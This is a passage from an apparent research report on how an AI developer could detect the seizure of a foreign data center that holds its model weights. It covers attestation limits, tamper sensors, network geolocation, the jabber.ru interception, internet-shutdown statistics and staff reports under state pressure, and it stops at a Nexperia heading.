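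Patching probably accounts for many unexpected versions and reboots. To fix one AMD flaw, operators had to update the processor's microcode and sometimes its security firmware, and AMD noted that attestation would show the fix only after a further update and a reboot. *Supporting SEV firmware hotload in KVM* (2025), a talk at the virtualization conference KVM Forum, described how an operator can update AMD's security firmware, or roll it back, without a reboot while customers' machines keep running. A machine can also become outdated without changing. When Intel (2026) released a TDX firmware update on 11 August, every machine without it was a version behind.

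An honest operator may be unable to explain a firmware update. A KVM Forum (2024) talk pointed out that customers may want to know what an update changed while the operator is still bound to secrecy about the flaw it fixes. AMD, for example, released fixes for its main server processors in November and December 2025 but first described the flaw publicly in August 2026. An operator's statement that it can't explain an update is therefore weaker evidence of a takeover than it sounds. The version number and the manufacturer's signature are better guides than the operator's explanation.

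None of these sources gives the number of affected machines, so they don't yield a rate of harmless failures. A developer could measure its own rate over the first few months at a new site. It could also ask the operator to announce firmware versions and maintenance times in advance, which would make an unannounced change more informative. (A patient captor could still wait for the next maintenance window.)

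### What a passing check leaves out

Machines keep passing attestation after a takeover as long as the captor doesn't tamper with them, because an attestation report has no field for who owns or occupies the building.

Suppose a site's camera feeds and badge records have cut out while its machines remain online, and the developer puts the chance of a takeover at 10%. It checks every machine, and all of them pass. Assume for illustration that this would happen in 80% of takeovers of this kind and 95% of ordinary failures of the building's systems. The likelihood ratio is 80/95, or 0.84, so the chance of a takeover falls only from 10% to about 9%. The developer learns that nobody has visibly changed the software protecting the weights, which may affect how urgently it needs to act, but it learns almost nothing about who is in charge.

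NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* states that the design doesn't cover physical attack and still relies on the operator to keep the machines powered, connected and running.

#### The time between checks

If the developer checks every hour and a takeover begins at a random moment, the next check comes half an hour later on average. Checking every minute would shorten this delay, but it wouldn't reveal a captor who changes nothing that the chips measure.

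A fresh report can also contain old measurements. Cohere says its repeated checks reflect the machine's current state. That is reasonable for the signature and the firmware version, but much of the evidence about software dates from startup. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) note in *Proof of Cloud* that AMD's hardware measures the protected virtual machine only at launch. Intel's has extra registers where the machine can record software it loads later. Neither continuously monitors running software, so the measurements may stay the same if somebody exploits a bug in approved software without loading anything new.

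The gap is more serious if machines keep their keys until they restart. In NVIDIA's acceptance test for a disabled key, the model should fail to decrypt "during boot or startup", so disabling the key may not affect a machine that is already running.

Birkholz and colleagues describe a watchdog timer that could close part of the gap. It sits in a protected part of the machine and forces a reboot unless fresh, favorable attestation results keep arriving. They had in mind malware that prevents a device from restarting, but the same timer would suit an AI server cut off from its developer. With a two-hour limit, the machine would reboot and lose its working key within two hours of losing contact, whatever the cause. However, any cable failure longer than two hours would also interrupt the server's work, and the developer would have to trust the timer to keep working in a building where many people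 might want to disable it.

#### Why the designers worried about software

Cloud companies sell confidential computing to customers who fear software attacks by a dishonest administrator, a hacker with an administrator's powers or another customer on the same server. Rezabek and colleagues explain that memory encryption also protects against some passive physical attacks, such as removing memory chips and examining them, but Intel and AMD exclude active hardware tampering from the attacks they aim to stop. Chantasantitam and colleagues also exclude such tampering, along with the physical swapping of GPUs.

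It is fairly sensible to assume that an ordinary cloud company won't tamper with its own servers. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a provider caught doing so would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain. But a government that has just seized a data center has already accepted the damage to its reputation, and may value the model weights more than future hosting contracts.

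Model owners want more protection than the commercial products promise. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) reports that, for the two highest of its five levels of weight security, the think tank RAND recommends confidential computing that includes protection against physical attack. RAND designed the levels for threats up to the most capable states.

Researchers have shown that physical access can undermine attestation, and The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reported another such result in September. In August, AMD said in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) that a separate attack required physical access and fell outside its threat model, but it still issued mitigations. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also treated the kind of physical attack it discussed as out of scope.

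A passing attestation report becomes weaker evidence the longer a suspected captor has had the machines. An hour after an unexplained loss of the cameras, the developer can probably still rely on one to show what the software is doing. After a month in which nobody it trusts has seen the hardware, the developer shouldn't release keys based on attestation alone.

### Tying a report to a known site

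Attestation doesn't reveal where a machine is, either, because a valid report can come from a genuine chip in another building. In research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, a client could verify a legitimate server but send its encrypted data to a malicious one. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that the researchers tested seven ways of linking the evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. The weakness affected systems in use, including one that Meta runs for WhatsApp.

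The simplest precaution is for the developer to record the identity of every chip before the machines go abroad, and later refuse keys to any chip that isn't on the list. According to Rezabek and colleagues, Intel's processors have a unique identifier that the protected virtual machine can read. AMD's reports may identify the individual chip or only the cloud provider, according to IETF's draft standard *CoRIM-SEV* (2024). The provider's identity is not specific enough, because it would stay the same after a swap between two of the provider's buildings.

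Rezabek and colleagues go further by having the data center's owner certify the TPMs in its own buildings. A TPM is a small security chip, found on many servers' circuit boards, that records what software the machine starts. The TPM and the main processor each report on overlapping parts of the startup, and the verifier compares the two reports. If an attacker combines a processor report from one machine with a TPM report from another, the measurements or the keys won't match.

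The researchers built this on Google Cloud servers with Intel TDX and formally proved that, under their assumptions, it stops relayed reports even if the attacker controls all of the host's software. But those assumptions may not hold in a takeover. They require the building's owner to protect the hardware from tampering and certify it honestly, and somebody to clear the sensitive keys from any machine that leaves. Whoever takes over the facility may be the owner, or may have locked the owner out. A certificate issued in January would also still be valid if the army seized the building in June.

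A developer could improve on this by certifying the TPMs itself when its engineers install the machines, so that the host couldn't add new ones. The certificate would still only describe the machines as they were on the day of installation. It would add evidence against a relay or a substitution, which would be most useful if the developer suspected that machines had left the site.

The Trusted Computing Group describes similar checks in current cloud practice. An operator can set a policy to check whether an approved manufacturer made a device and whether the device is in the expected data center, and customers can verify serial numbers. Much of this depends on the operator's records. The group concedes that unexplained software hashes offer no meaningful assurance if a state compels the provider to install compromised software. An AI developer is in a better position than most cloud customers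 because it can write the protected software and set the reference values itself, but it still depends on others for the underlying firmware.

How long a machine takes to reply over the network can give an independent hint of its location. But a seized building stays in the same place, so even perfect proof of location would not show who controls the machine.

### What tamper sensors add

A technician can open a server without changing its software, and the attestation report will be the same afterwards. A chassis switch detects the opening, and with a small battery it can record it even when the machine has no power. The developer can then tell whether the opening came before or after other events. If the lid opens ten minutes before a restart and the firmware version is different afterwards, that suggests somebody worked on the machine, but it doesn't show whether the person was an engineer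 with a repair order.

How strongly an unscheduled server opening suggests a takeover depends on what else could explain the outage. Suppose, again with invented figures, that such openings follow 40% of takeovers within a day but only 2% of ordinary network failures. An opening is then 20 times as likely after a takeover as after a network failure, and the developer should take it seriously. After a fire or a power surge, however, engineers open servers to see what has survived. If openings follow 30% of those events, they are only about 1.3 times as likely after a takeover.

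Sensors can also act without the developer. Some hardware security modules, the hardened devices in which banks and cloud companies store their most valuable keys, erase those keys when they detect an intrusion. An AI server could erase its working key in the same way, and the host couldn't prevent this by cutting the network. The weights would remain encrypted on the disk and the developer would still have its own copy, so a false trigger would cause only some downtime. If the site had also lost contact, the machine would stay off until the connection returned.

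A whole server is harder to protect this way than a small sealed box, because large AI servers have many cables, often have cooling pipes, and need regular repairs, so legitimate openings are common. A simple lid switch mainly defends against careless or hurried people, and a captor with several weeks and skilled engineers may get around it.

Protection inside the chip would be harder to avoid. *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) reported in November that AMD was building protection into the silicon against attacks through the back of the chip. The chips appear to be from its Versal line, which customers configure for specialized tasks, rather than the server processors and GPUs that run large models. For now, a developer that wants tamper evidence from an AI server will probably have to specify its own switches, battery and signed log, and have them installed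 before the server is sent abroad.

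## What can network measurements show?

A developer can gather some evidence about a foreign site from outside the building, and often from outside the country, by timing the site's replies, tracing the path its packets take, and searching public records of routes and certificates. The host can influence many of these measurements, but it can't secretly edit a record that somebody else made abroad. Network measurements are good at showing where a machine is and sometimes reveal new equipment in front of it, but they are much worse at showing who runs the building.

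### Paths to a single facility

Data crosses the internet in packets, which pass through a series of routers called hops. A tool called traceroute lists the hops by sending packets that expire after one hop, then two, then three, so that each router in turn reports an expired packet. Some routers don't send these reports, which leaves gaps in the list. A developer that traces the path to its site every few minutes, from several countries, soon learns what the path normally looks like.

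Network paths change constantly for ordinary reasons, such as a cable repair or a cheaper contract between two carriers, so where a path changes matters more than the fact that it changed. A new hop halfway across Europe has no bearing on a site in the Gulf. But if a new hop appears directly in front of the developer's machines while other customers in the building keep their old path, somebody has probably reconfigured the host's network for this one customer. The new hop may be a wiretap or a firewall that the operator forgot to mention.

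The route announcements that networks exchange give less detail, and public projects such as RouteViews archive them. If the site's addresses disappear from the announcements, a router has failed or somebody has withdrawn the route. If another network starts announcing the addresses, that network now receives the developer's traffic. A planned change of carrier looks the same, but the operator should be able to name the new carrier. Announcements often come from a carrier's router in a different building, so they can continue for days while the site is offline.

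### How delay limits distance

Light in glass fiber travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or roughly 200,000 km per second. The time a reply takes therefore limits how far away the responding machine can be:

r = ½ × RTT × ⅔c

Here r is the greatest possible distance, RTT is the round-trip time, and c is the speed of light in a vacuum. The formula includes ½ because the signal travels out and back. If a reply takes 0.79 milliseconds, the machine is at most ½ × 0.00079 s × 200,000 km/s = 79 km away. Measurements from several known places each give a circle around that place, and the machine must lie where all the circles overlap.

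The host can delay a reply but can't send it back faster than the fiber allows. A short delay therefore shows that the responding machine is close, while a long one shows very little about where it is. From 11,000 km away, even a reply with no added delay takes 110 milliseconds, and a machine almost anywhere within that distance could produce the same timing, so a developer on another continent needs measuring points near the site.

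*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, June 2026) reports a test of this method on rented GPUs. The test used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices (probes) with published locations. One of the rented machines, an NVIDIA B200, didn't answer ordinary pings, so the researchers had the probes trace a path to one of its open ports. Of the 169 probes that got a response, one reported a time under a millisecond, although its registered location was much too far away for that. The location was evidently wrong, so the researchers discarded that probe. The other 168 placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed data center and ruled out all 11 decoy locations. The nearest probe supplied the 79 km limit in the example above.

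Results depend heavily on how close the probes are. An earlier test measured the delay between a machine and 30 fixed points, and the tightest limit only placed the machine within 3,168 km of one of them. The test rejected nine decoy locations but accepted Reykjavik, more than 3,000 km from the machine's claimed site in Sofia. Rejecting the decoys was fairly easy because they were all far away, in cities such as Sydney and New York. For another machine, an older V100, the nearest honest probe limited the distance to 298 km, and the method placed the machine within 270 km of its claimed site. Neither result is precise enough to distinguish a data center from a warehouse in the same city.

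The method has several assumptions:

- Enough of the probes are honest, and their published locations are right.
- At least one honest probe is near the site. In a country where the host is the state, the developer may want its own probes just across the border as well.
- Signals travel through fiber. Radio and laser links through air or space are faster, and at the full speed of light the 79 km limit would be 118 km.
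- The machine that answers is the one the developer cares about.

The last assumption fails if somebody moves the GPUs and leaves a relay at the old site, a small computer that answers for them, because the delays would still look right. Alpay and Alpay propose combining the location test with a fingerprint of the GPU, a map of tiny timing differences inside the chip. The map stayed almost constant on one GPU during six hours at full load, and a relay without that chip couldn't reproduce it. However, the probes timed an ordinary network connection that didn't involve the GPU, so the relay could answer the timed packets itself and forward the slower fingerprint request to the real chip. The combination therefore looks weaker against a capable host than the researchers suggest, though they acknowledge that a host with physical control can cut the power or refuse to run the test.

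A chip that signs its own timed replies would be harder to imitate. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a plan for chips to identify themselves with a built-in key and answer pings from trusted servers near the main data-center hubs. A rudimentary version already works on NVIDIA's H100, and NVIDIA has confirmed that it is developing its own version, which uses NVIDIA-run servers. But signing takes time, and every extra millisecond adds 100 km to the radius within which the chip could be located.

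A failed location test would be serious for a developer that suspects a takeover, because few ordinary faults make a machine answer from the wrong place. A passing test only makes it less likely that the machines have left the area.

### Interception at jabber.ru

Someone with access to a hosting company's network can read a customer's traffic without touching the customer's machines. The best-documented example is the interception of traffic to jabber.ru, a Russian instant-messaging service that ran on one server at the German hosting company Hetzner and two virtual servers at Linode, also in Germany. *Encrypted traffic interception on Hetzner and Linode* (ValdikSS, 2023) gives the investigators' account.

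On 16 October 2023 the service's administrator connected to it and got the message "Certificate has expired". This kind of certificate, which websites also use, is a signed file that ties a name such as jabber.ru to an encryption key. It is separate from the chip certificates used in attestation. Every certificate on the server was up to date. The expired one was not among them, and it used a key that the administrator's software had never created.

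The investigators found that somebody was intercepting connections on port 5222, the main port for users of the service. The intercepting machine presented its own certificate, decrypted what users sent, and forwarded it to the real server over a second encrypted connection. Connections on another port, 5223, worked normally.

The investigators first suspected that somebody had hacked the server. They checked its logs, its programs and their modification dates, its running processes and a copy of its memory. The only odd entry they found showed that the Hetzner server had lost its network link for 19 seconds on 18 July.

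The evidence outside the server was much better. Certificate authorities, which issue these certificates, record them in searchable public logs. The logs held six certificates for the service's domain names that its operators had not requested. The earliest was dated 18 April, and two were dated 18 July, around the time of the 19-second interruption. At Linode, the affected virtual servers connected to the internet through a device from an unidentified manufacturer, while a comparable customer's server used a Cisco router. Traceroute also found an extra hop in front of one of the affected servers. Connections to the intercepted port ended at hop 13, where the interceptor answered, while connections to other ports reached the real server at hop 14.

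An outside scanner had recorded one of the rogue certificates in use at Linode by 21 July, which confirms about 90 days of interception. If the interception began with the first rogue certificate in April, it lasted six months. It ended because nobody renewed the 90-day certificate for jabber.ru, although somebody had obtained a new one for the service's other name, xmpp.ru, three days before the expiry. The interception stopped soon after the investigators began testing and complained to the two companies on 18 October. The extra hop remained on at least one Linode server two days later.

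ValdikSS inferred that German police had ordered both companies to set up the interception, mainly because somebody had reconfigured two unrelated companies' networks to intercept the same small customer's traffic, and a hacker would have had to break into both. The investigators also tested about 20 similar services for an unusual encryption setting they had seen on the intercepting machine. None of them had it, which suggests a targeted operation. This evidence makes a state order the most likely explanation, but ValdikSS's report has not been officially confirmed, and neither company had given an adequate reply by 20 October.

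This case resembles covert access under legal compulsion, except that whoever did it took control of the network path and left the servers alone. Attestation would probably have passed throughout, since nobody had changed the software it measures. The link loss alone was almost useless as a warning, because replacing a cable or restarting a switch causes the same gap. It was informative only when compared with the certificates from the same day, and nobody made that comparison for three months.

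ValdikSS lists several precautions that could have exposed the interception on its first day. One is a free service that searches the certificate logs and sends an email whenever a new certificate appears for a chosen name. The main harmless explanation for such an alert is that one of the AI developer's own staff or suppliers ordered the certificate. The developer can check this without asking the host, which is an unusual advantage.

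A developer can protect its own connections to the site by accepting only a key fixed in advance, so that a rogue certificate doesn't work. Customers who connect through a public name are more exposed. Intercepting their connections would give the host their questions and the model's answers, but not the weights.

Name lookups can also fail for reasons unrelated to the site. On 5 May 2026, the registry for Germany's .de names began publishing faulty digital signatures during routine maintenance. The servers worldwide that check these signatures then rejected every request for a .de address, according to the Cloudflare review *Natural disasters and government interference* (Ohlsen, 2026). A facility with a .de name could have seemed to go offline while its machines, cables and routes all worked. Connecting to the site's numerical address, which needs no name lookup, would have ruled out a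 takeover within minutes as the cause of the apparent outage.

### Traffic leaving the site

Copying model weights over the network produces outbound traffic. A terabyte leaving in 15 minutes would stand out, although a routine backup might look the same. A captor could instead spread the terabyte over 30 days at about 3 megabits per second, which is 0.003% of the capacity of a 100-gigabit link.

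The developer also can't see most of the host's network links. It can measure what its own machines send, but once somebody has copied the weights to another computer, the copy can leave over any link in the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device designed to record everything that enters or leaves an AI data center. The device needs a tap on every external link, and the design assumes that somebody physically monitors the site so that no traffic bypasses the taps. A host in control of the building could end that monitoring or carry out a disk. Unusual outbound traffic may therefore expose a careless thief, but normal traffic is very weak evidence that the weights are still safe.

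### When a whole country goes offline

Governments shut down internet access across whole countries often enough for researchers to study how deliberate shutdowns differ from accidental outages. *Destination Unreachable* (Bischof, Pitcher and colleagues, 2023) covers 219 government-ordered shutdowns in 35 countries and 714 spontaneous outages in 150 countries, all national in scale and dating from January 2018 to the start of August 2021.

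Most of the events were found with IODA, a project that monitors three signals. It counts the addresses that networks announce, probes about 4.2 million blocks of addresses to see which respond, and measures the stray traffic that arrives at a set of unused addresses. An event normally had to appear in at least two of these signals, but one was enough if an outside source confirmed it.

To decide which events were deliberate, the researchers used a list from the digital-rights organization Access Now, which gathers reports from news media, companies and people on the ground. They counted an event as a shutdown if it matched the country and date of a full shutdown on that list, or if they had recorded it themselves as government-ordered or exam-related. (Some governments switch off the internet during school exams to prevent cheating.) They counted everything else as spontaneous, so the spontaneous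 outages include any shutdown that nobody reported.

For timing, they compared only the events that IODA had measured, which were 182 shutdowns and 729 outages. (The paper's outage total varies slightly between sections.)

| | Shutdowns | Spontaneous outages |
|---|---|---|
| Median duration | 5.5 hours | 2 hours |
| Duration a multiple of 30 minutes | Over 55% | 15% |
| Start on the hour or half hour | 87.4% | 39.6% |
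| Median time between starts of successive events in the same country | 1 day | 39 days |
| Next event exactly 1, 2, 3 or 4 days later | 67.7% | 0.17% |
| Visible in all three signals | 94.5% | 55.3% |

An official order tends to take effect at a round time, while a transformer can fail at any minute. The 39.6% for spontaneous outages is partly an artifact of IODA recording times in steps of 5 or 10 minutes. Shutdowns also cluster at night, with 72.1% starting between midnight and 6 a.m. local time. The table simplifies recurrence, since repeat shutdowns came much sooner than repeat spontaneous outages, but only half of the countries with a shutdown had another during the period, compared with 72% of those with a spontaneous outage.

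Political events were a strong sign too. The chance of a shutdown was 1.6% on election days, against 0.1% on other days. It was 0.9% on days with a protest and 28.6% on days with a coup, though the data include only seven coups, two of them with shutdowns. Spontaneous outages were about as common on election days (0.3%) as on other days (0.2%). Some of the election-day difference in shutdowns may come from the labels, since an outage on election day is more likely to attract reporters and end up on Access Now's list.

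The type of government was less useful for telling shutdowns from spontaneous outages. Countries with shutdowns were the least democratic, but countries with spontaneous outages also scored well below those with neither on democracy, perhaps because authoritarian governments tend to invest less in infrastructure. A developer shouldn't assume that every outage in an authoritarian country is deliberate.

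The timing figures largely reflect how three governments shut down the internet. Myanmar, Syria and Iraq account for 143 of the 182 shutdowns, and many of these were nightly cuts after Myanmar's 2021 coup or exam shutdowns in Syria and Iraq. A government cutting the internet for the first time might behave quite differently.

### Uganda, Iran and Tanzania

Uganda's shutdown in January 2026 fits the pattern closely. The regulator's order to mobile operators took effect at 6 p.m. on 13 January, two days before the presidential election. According to Cloudflare, traffic at the national exchange point fell from about 72 gigabits per second to 1. Access partly returned on 17 January, after the authorities declared the incumbent the winner, and fully on 26 January. As late as 5 January, officials had called talk of a shutdown "false, misleading". For a developer with machines in Uganda, the election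 date and the similar shutdown during the 2021 election would have been better guides than the government's denial.

Iran had two national shutdowns within two months. The first began at around 8 p.m. local time on 8 January, several hours after nearly all of the country's IPv6 addresses, the newer type, disappeared from route announcements. Cloudflare thought this might have been an early sign of the shutdown but probably not its direct cause, since the older IPv4 addresses stayed largely in place and traffic continued for hours. The second shutdown began at around 10:30 a.m. on 28 February, during military strikes, with no such early sign. IPv6 announcements were already volatile before it and stayed that way.

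Vanishing routes are not a reliable warning sign, because they appeared in only one of the two shutdowns. A developer that waited for them would have missed the February shutdown, which was much longer than the other. According to Ohlsen, it began to end on 26 May, after 88 days.

Two outages in Tanzania allow a comparison between a deliberate and an accidental failure. On 29 October 2025, the country went offline amid violent protests during its presidential election. Cloudflare reported that traffic first fell at around 12:30 p.m. On 27 June 2026, a power failure cut traffic sharply for at least five hours. Ohlsen describes the telemetry from the two events as nearly identical, although the first was a government action and the second an infrastructure failure. The election therefore indicated the cause of the first outage better than the traffic data did.

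Start times can also mislead. Shutdowns usually start on the hour or half hour, and Cloudflare puts the start of the Republic of Congo's election blackout in March at around 6:30 a.m. But one of Cuba's grid collapses that month began at around 6:30 p.m., and a fault at the British provider TalkTalk began at around 7 a.m. Sudan's ten exam shutdowns in April started at 1:45 p.m., outside this pattern. Their consistent length, about three and a half hours each, was more revealing.

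### Why a building is different

A national shutdown is deliberate, but for the developer it is still an ordinary outage if nobody is trying to gain control of the facility. The figures from Bischof and colleagues therefore compare two kinds of ordinary outage, so they can't provide likelihood ratios for a takeover. Several of the patterns are also different for a single building than for a whole country.

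Round start times are much less useful here, because operators also schedule maintenance on the hour. If a single site goes silent at exactly 2 a.m., a good first guess is a planned repair that nobody announced. Round durations don't help with an urgent decision, since the developer learns the duration only when the outage is over. The one-day recurrence reflects exams and curfews, but a captor has to seize a building only once, so the outage may not recur.

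A government that shuts down the internet wants people to lose their connection, so the loss is bound to be visible, but a captor that wants to use the model may prefer to keep everything connected and looking normal, as the jabber.ru interceptor did for months.

National measurements may not include the facility. Bischof and colleagues left out events that affected only a region or a single network, and one data center has too few addresses to change a national total. Governments may also exempt important sites from a shutdown. In Iran, selected users kept access to approved websites. If the host government has promised to keep a data center connected during shutdowns, and has done so before, a lost connection there during the next shutdown is more suspicious than one elsewhere.

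Political timing is probably the indicator that applies best to takeovers. An election, a mass protest or a coup gives a government more reason to shut down the internet or seize a building. But neither this study nor Cloudflare's reports include seizures, so the size of the effect on takeovers is unknown.

### Testing a claimed cause

An operator that regains contact, or a government spokesman, will usually give a reason for the outage. The developer can often check that reason against evidence from other sources.

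| Claimed cause | Outside check | Evidence against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Grid failure | Grid operator's notices, and traffic from nearby networks | Nearby networks without backup power carry normal traffic |
| Cable cut | Carriers' notices, and other networks on the same cable | Networks with no other route still work |
| Fault affecting the whole building | Other tenants' public servers | Only the developer's machines are silent |
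| National shutdown | Cloudflare's and IODA's public data | The country's traffic is normal |
| Large fire or missile strike | Satellite images, local photographs | The building looks intact after the alleged event |

The times given in an explanation of an outage should match the changes in network traffic. On 31 January, Ukraine's energy minister said two high-voltage lines had malfunctioned at 10:42 a.m., and Cloudflare saw traffic from Moldova, Kyiv and Kharkiv begin to fall at around 10:42. In February, the Dominican Republic's state-owned transmission company said it had fully restored the grid at 11:53 p.m., and traffic returned to normal at around midnight. If an operator blames a power failure that began an hour after its site's traffic stopped, it still has to explain that first hour.

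Grid companies often belong to the state, so their outage notices aren't independent evidence when the state is the suspected captor. Traffic measurements taken from abroad are harder to fake, because supporting a false claim of a regional blackout would require many unrelated networks to lose traffic at the same time. Even a real blackout doesn't rule out a takeover, because the developer still needs to know why the site's generators failed.

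Traffic from a building's other tenants can help show how far a fault extends. Cloudflare's *What Took the Internet Offline in Q3 2026* (2026) covers two failures in single buildings, both summarized in Lagonsin's *Cloudflare records 49 global internet disruptions in Q3* (2026). In Honduras, a power failure at a site where networks connect to one another hit at least 11 major providers and cut national web traffic by 63% for about three hours. In Phoenix, a cooling failure at a data center stopped almost all of the internet company Namecheap's traffic. When many unrelated companies in one building go offline in the same minute, a fault in the building is a natural explanation, although soldiers cutting the main power would have the same effect.

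An outage is more worrying if other companies' servers in the same building keep working. Before any crisis, a developer can find out which companies have public servers there and regularly test a few of them from abroad. If they all still respond when the developer's machines do not, a site-wide blackout is very unlikely. The remaining explanations are a fault in the developer's own equipment or connection, or an action against the developer in particular. To tell these apart, the developer needs to know which of the other companies share its power supply and which share its carrier.

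Satellite images may be the only independent check on a fire or a missile strike. On 21 July 2026 Iran's Revolutionary Guard announced that it had destroyed Amazon's main data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. BTW Media reported that Amazon, Bahrain and the United States had not confirmed this, and that Amazon's status page showed no new effect. But the page was a poor test because earlier strikes had already taken that region offline. The Guard then released detailed satellite images of damage at two sites. OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show* reports that Bloomberg reviewed independent, less detailed images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, and that these supported the Guard's claim.

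The war also showed how easily such images can become unavailable. In March the satellite company Planet Labs began to delay its Middle East images by 14 days. On 4 April it announced that it would indefinitely withhold images taken from 9 March onward, because the US government had asked all image providers to do so, according to Shakil (2026) of Reuters. In an email to customers obtained by Columbia Journalism Review, Planet described the request as voluntary. A competitor, Vantor, told Reuters that the government had not contacted it, but Vantor was already limiting who could buy images of parts of the region (The American Bazaar, 2026). Planet would still release images case by case for urgent needs, so an AI developer might have obtained one by asking. Planet had restored its Middle East service by early July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026).

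Satellites could test a claimed blackout by showing whether a district is dark at night. The satellites that map night lights pass over only once or twice a night. Each pixel in their images is several hundred meters across, so they could confirm a dark neighborhood more easily than a dark building. Sentinel-2's free daylight images are much sharper, at about 10 meters per pixel. If the sky is clear, they can show a collapsed roof or a large burn mark, but not soldiers at the gate.

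## How far can reports from people on site be trusted?

People inside a facility can see who is giving the orders, which no attestation report or satellite image shows. But they can be mistaken, and whoever controls the building can frighten them, silence them or win them over. A developer therefore has to judge the person's situation as well as the report.

### What people notice that machines don't

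Most people at a foreign site work for the local operator or its contractors, and the developer may have only a few engineers there. Any of these people could report that officials are at the gate. Fire inspectors, tax auditors and police investigating a theft also visit data centers, so the useful details are which agency sent the visitors, what they asked for and whether they left.

A legal order is better evidence than an eyewitness account because it states the authority, the date and the powers granted, and a lawyer outside the building can check it with the court or ministry. A technician watching officials walk in couldn't tell whether they had an order to inspect the wiring or one that hands management to a state agency.

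New guards may mean only that the operator has changed security companies. The developer can ask whether the old guards expected to leave, and who now keeps the list of permitted visitors. If guards turn away the developer's engineers while the machines keep running, that is close to the definition of a takeover. A badge fault could explain it, but only for an hour or two, because staff can check passports and open the door by hand.

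First-hand detail matters a lot because the developer can often compare it with its telemetry, as when a technician reports seeing two men in uniform unplug a particular switch at 2:10 p.m. A vague report such as "the army is here" may be a rumor even if five colleagues repeat it, because they may all have heard it from the same driver.

### Four reasons a report may mislead

People on site often don't know whether a takeover is happening. If a court serves an order on the operator's owner across town, a technician in the machine hall can honestly say that same day that nothing has changed.

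People on site may also know what happened but be legally forbidden to tell. Several countries let investigators attach a gag order, which requires secrecy, to a demand for data. In the United States, the FBI can do this with a national security letter. An employee under such an order may say that all is well, or may talk freely but refuse to discuss one subject. That refusal is some evidence of an order, though company lawyers also tell staff to keep quiet about accidents and pay disputes. Some companies regularly publish a "warrant canary", a statement that they have received no secret orders, and stop publishing it if they receive one. A developer could ask its operator for such a statement every month. But a court may treat the omission as a breach of the gag order, and a cautious new lawyer may stop the statements even if no order has arrived.

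A person under threat may say whatever the host wants, including that a cable has failed. The story can be fluent and detailed because the host can supply the details.

Staff loyal to the host may not think they are misleading anyone. The host may pay their wages or govern the country they live in, and they may believe the developer is the one breaking the agreement.

Reassurance from staff is therefore weak evidence against a takeover. Suppose, with invented figures, that staff say everything is normal in 90% of ordinary outages and 60% of takeovers. Reassurance is then two-thirds as likely in a takeover as in an outage, so it lowers a 10% chance of a takeover only to about 7%. A first-hand report of soldiers in the machine hall might follow 20% of takeovers and 0.5% of outages. Such a report is 40 times as likely in a takeover, so it raises the same 10% to about 82%. The increase would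 be much smaller after a missile strike, when soldiers enter buildings for other reasons.

The best-documented cases of pressure on staff come from businesses other than AI hosting, among them two app stores, a brewer and a chipmaker.

### Google and Apple in Moscow, September 2021

On 19 August 2021, Russia's internet regulator ordered Apple and Google to disable access to an app that helped people cast protest votes, made by supporters of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. On 16 September, the regulator threatened the companies with massive fines, according to Meduza's *We know this stuff is complicated but* (2021), and both had to appear before a committee of Russia's senate, Good Morning America reported. Apple and Google removed the app the next day.

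The public learned part of the reason almost at once from an anonymous source. Fortune (2021) carried a Bloomberg report in which a person close to Google said officials had threatened to imprison its local employees. Sources told the New York Times that the authorities had named specific people. AppleInsider's *Russian agents threatened Apple and Google employees over protest vote apps* summarizes a fuller account from the Washington Post. In that account, agents went to the homes of Google's and Apple's executives in Moscow and gave them 24 hours to get the app removed or face prison. Google moved its executive to a hotel under an assumed name, hoping that other guests and hotel security would give some protection. The agents came to the hotel room and repeated the deadline.

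Google must have heard about the first visit quickly, since it arranged the hotel, but these accounts don't describe how the news reached it. They also don't mention any loss of remote access. The agents had no need to cut it, because they wanted the companies to act for them, so telemetry from Russian machines would have given no warning.

A host could use the same threat to make a developer release or renew keys. The employee's report would then be true and would come with a demand.

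### Baltika, July 2023

On 16 July 2023 the Russian government published a decree that put Baltika, the Russian subsidiary of the Danish brewer Carlsberg, under the temporary management of a federal agency. Carlsberg issued *Presidential decree places Baltika Breweries under temporary Russian state administration* (2023) at 9:23 that evening, Copenhagen time, citing the published decree and saying that the Russian authorities had told it nothing officially. Staff may have phoned earlier, but the announcement relied on a document anyone could read. An AI developer could have a lawyer watch the host country's official gazette for similar notices, at little cost and no risk to anyone on site.

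Three days later Carlsberg said that Baltika's management had changed without its knowledge or approval, according to Fortune's *Russia escalates war on seized western assets, transferring local Danone, Carlsberg units* (2023). The new director was Taimuraz Bolloev, a former Baltika president and a friend of President Putin. Carlsberg had thousands of possible sources at Baltika, but all of them now had a reason to stop talking. By 16 August it was in contact with none of Baltika's 8,400 employees and had only limited contact with the authorities, according to Cyprus Mail's *Carlsberg in the dark over Russian business after shock seizure* (2023).

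The public record doesn't show whether anyone cut the computer links between Baltika and Copenhagen. *Carlsberg's Russian beer empire faces nationalization under Putin's crackdown, CEO fears* (Prakash, 2023) cites a Carlsberg spokesperson, who said that the Russian business had been highly integrated with the rest of the group and that Carlsberg had spent the past year separating it for a sale. Some links may therefore have been removed before the decree, for harmless reasons. A developer that is renegotiating or winding down a hosting contract could find a lost connection just as hard to interpret.

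Having familiar people in charge doesn't prove who controls a company. Carlsberg said that two longtime employees bought Baltika in December 2024. In August 2025 Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation alleged that a billionaire close to Putin had quietly taken control of the company (The Moscow Times, *Firm Linked to Putin Ally Acquired Russia’s Largest Brewer After Carlsberg Exit*, 2025). The foundation is a political opponent of the Kremlin, and its claim remains an allegation.

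### Nexperia, October 2025 to late 2026

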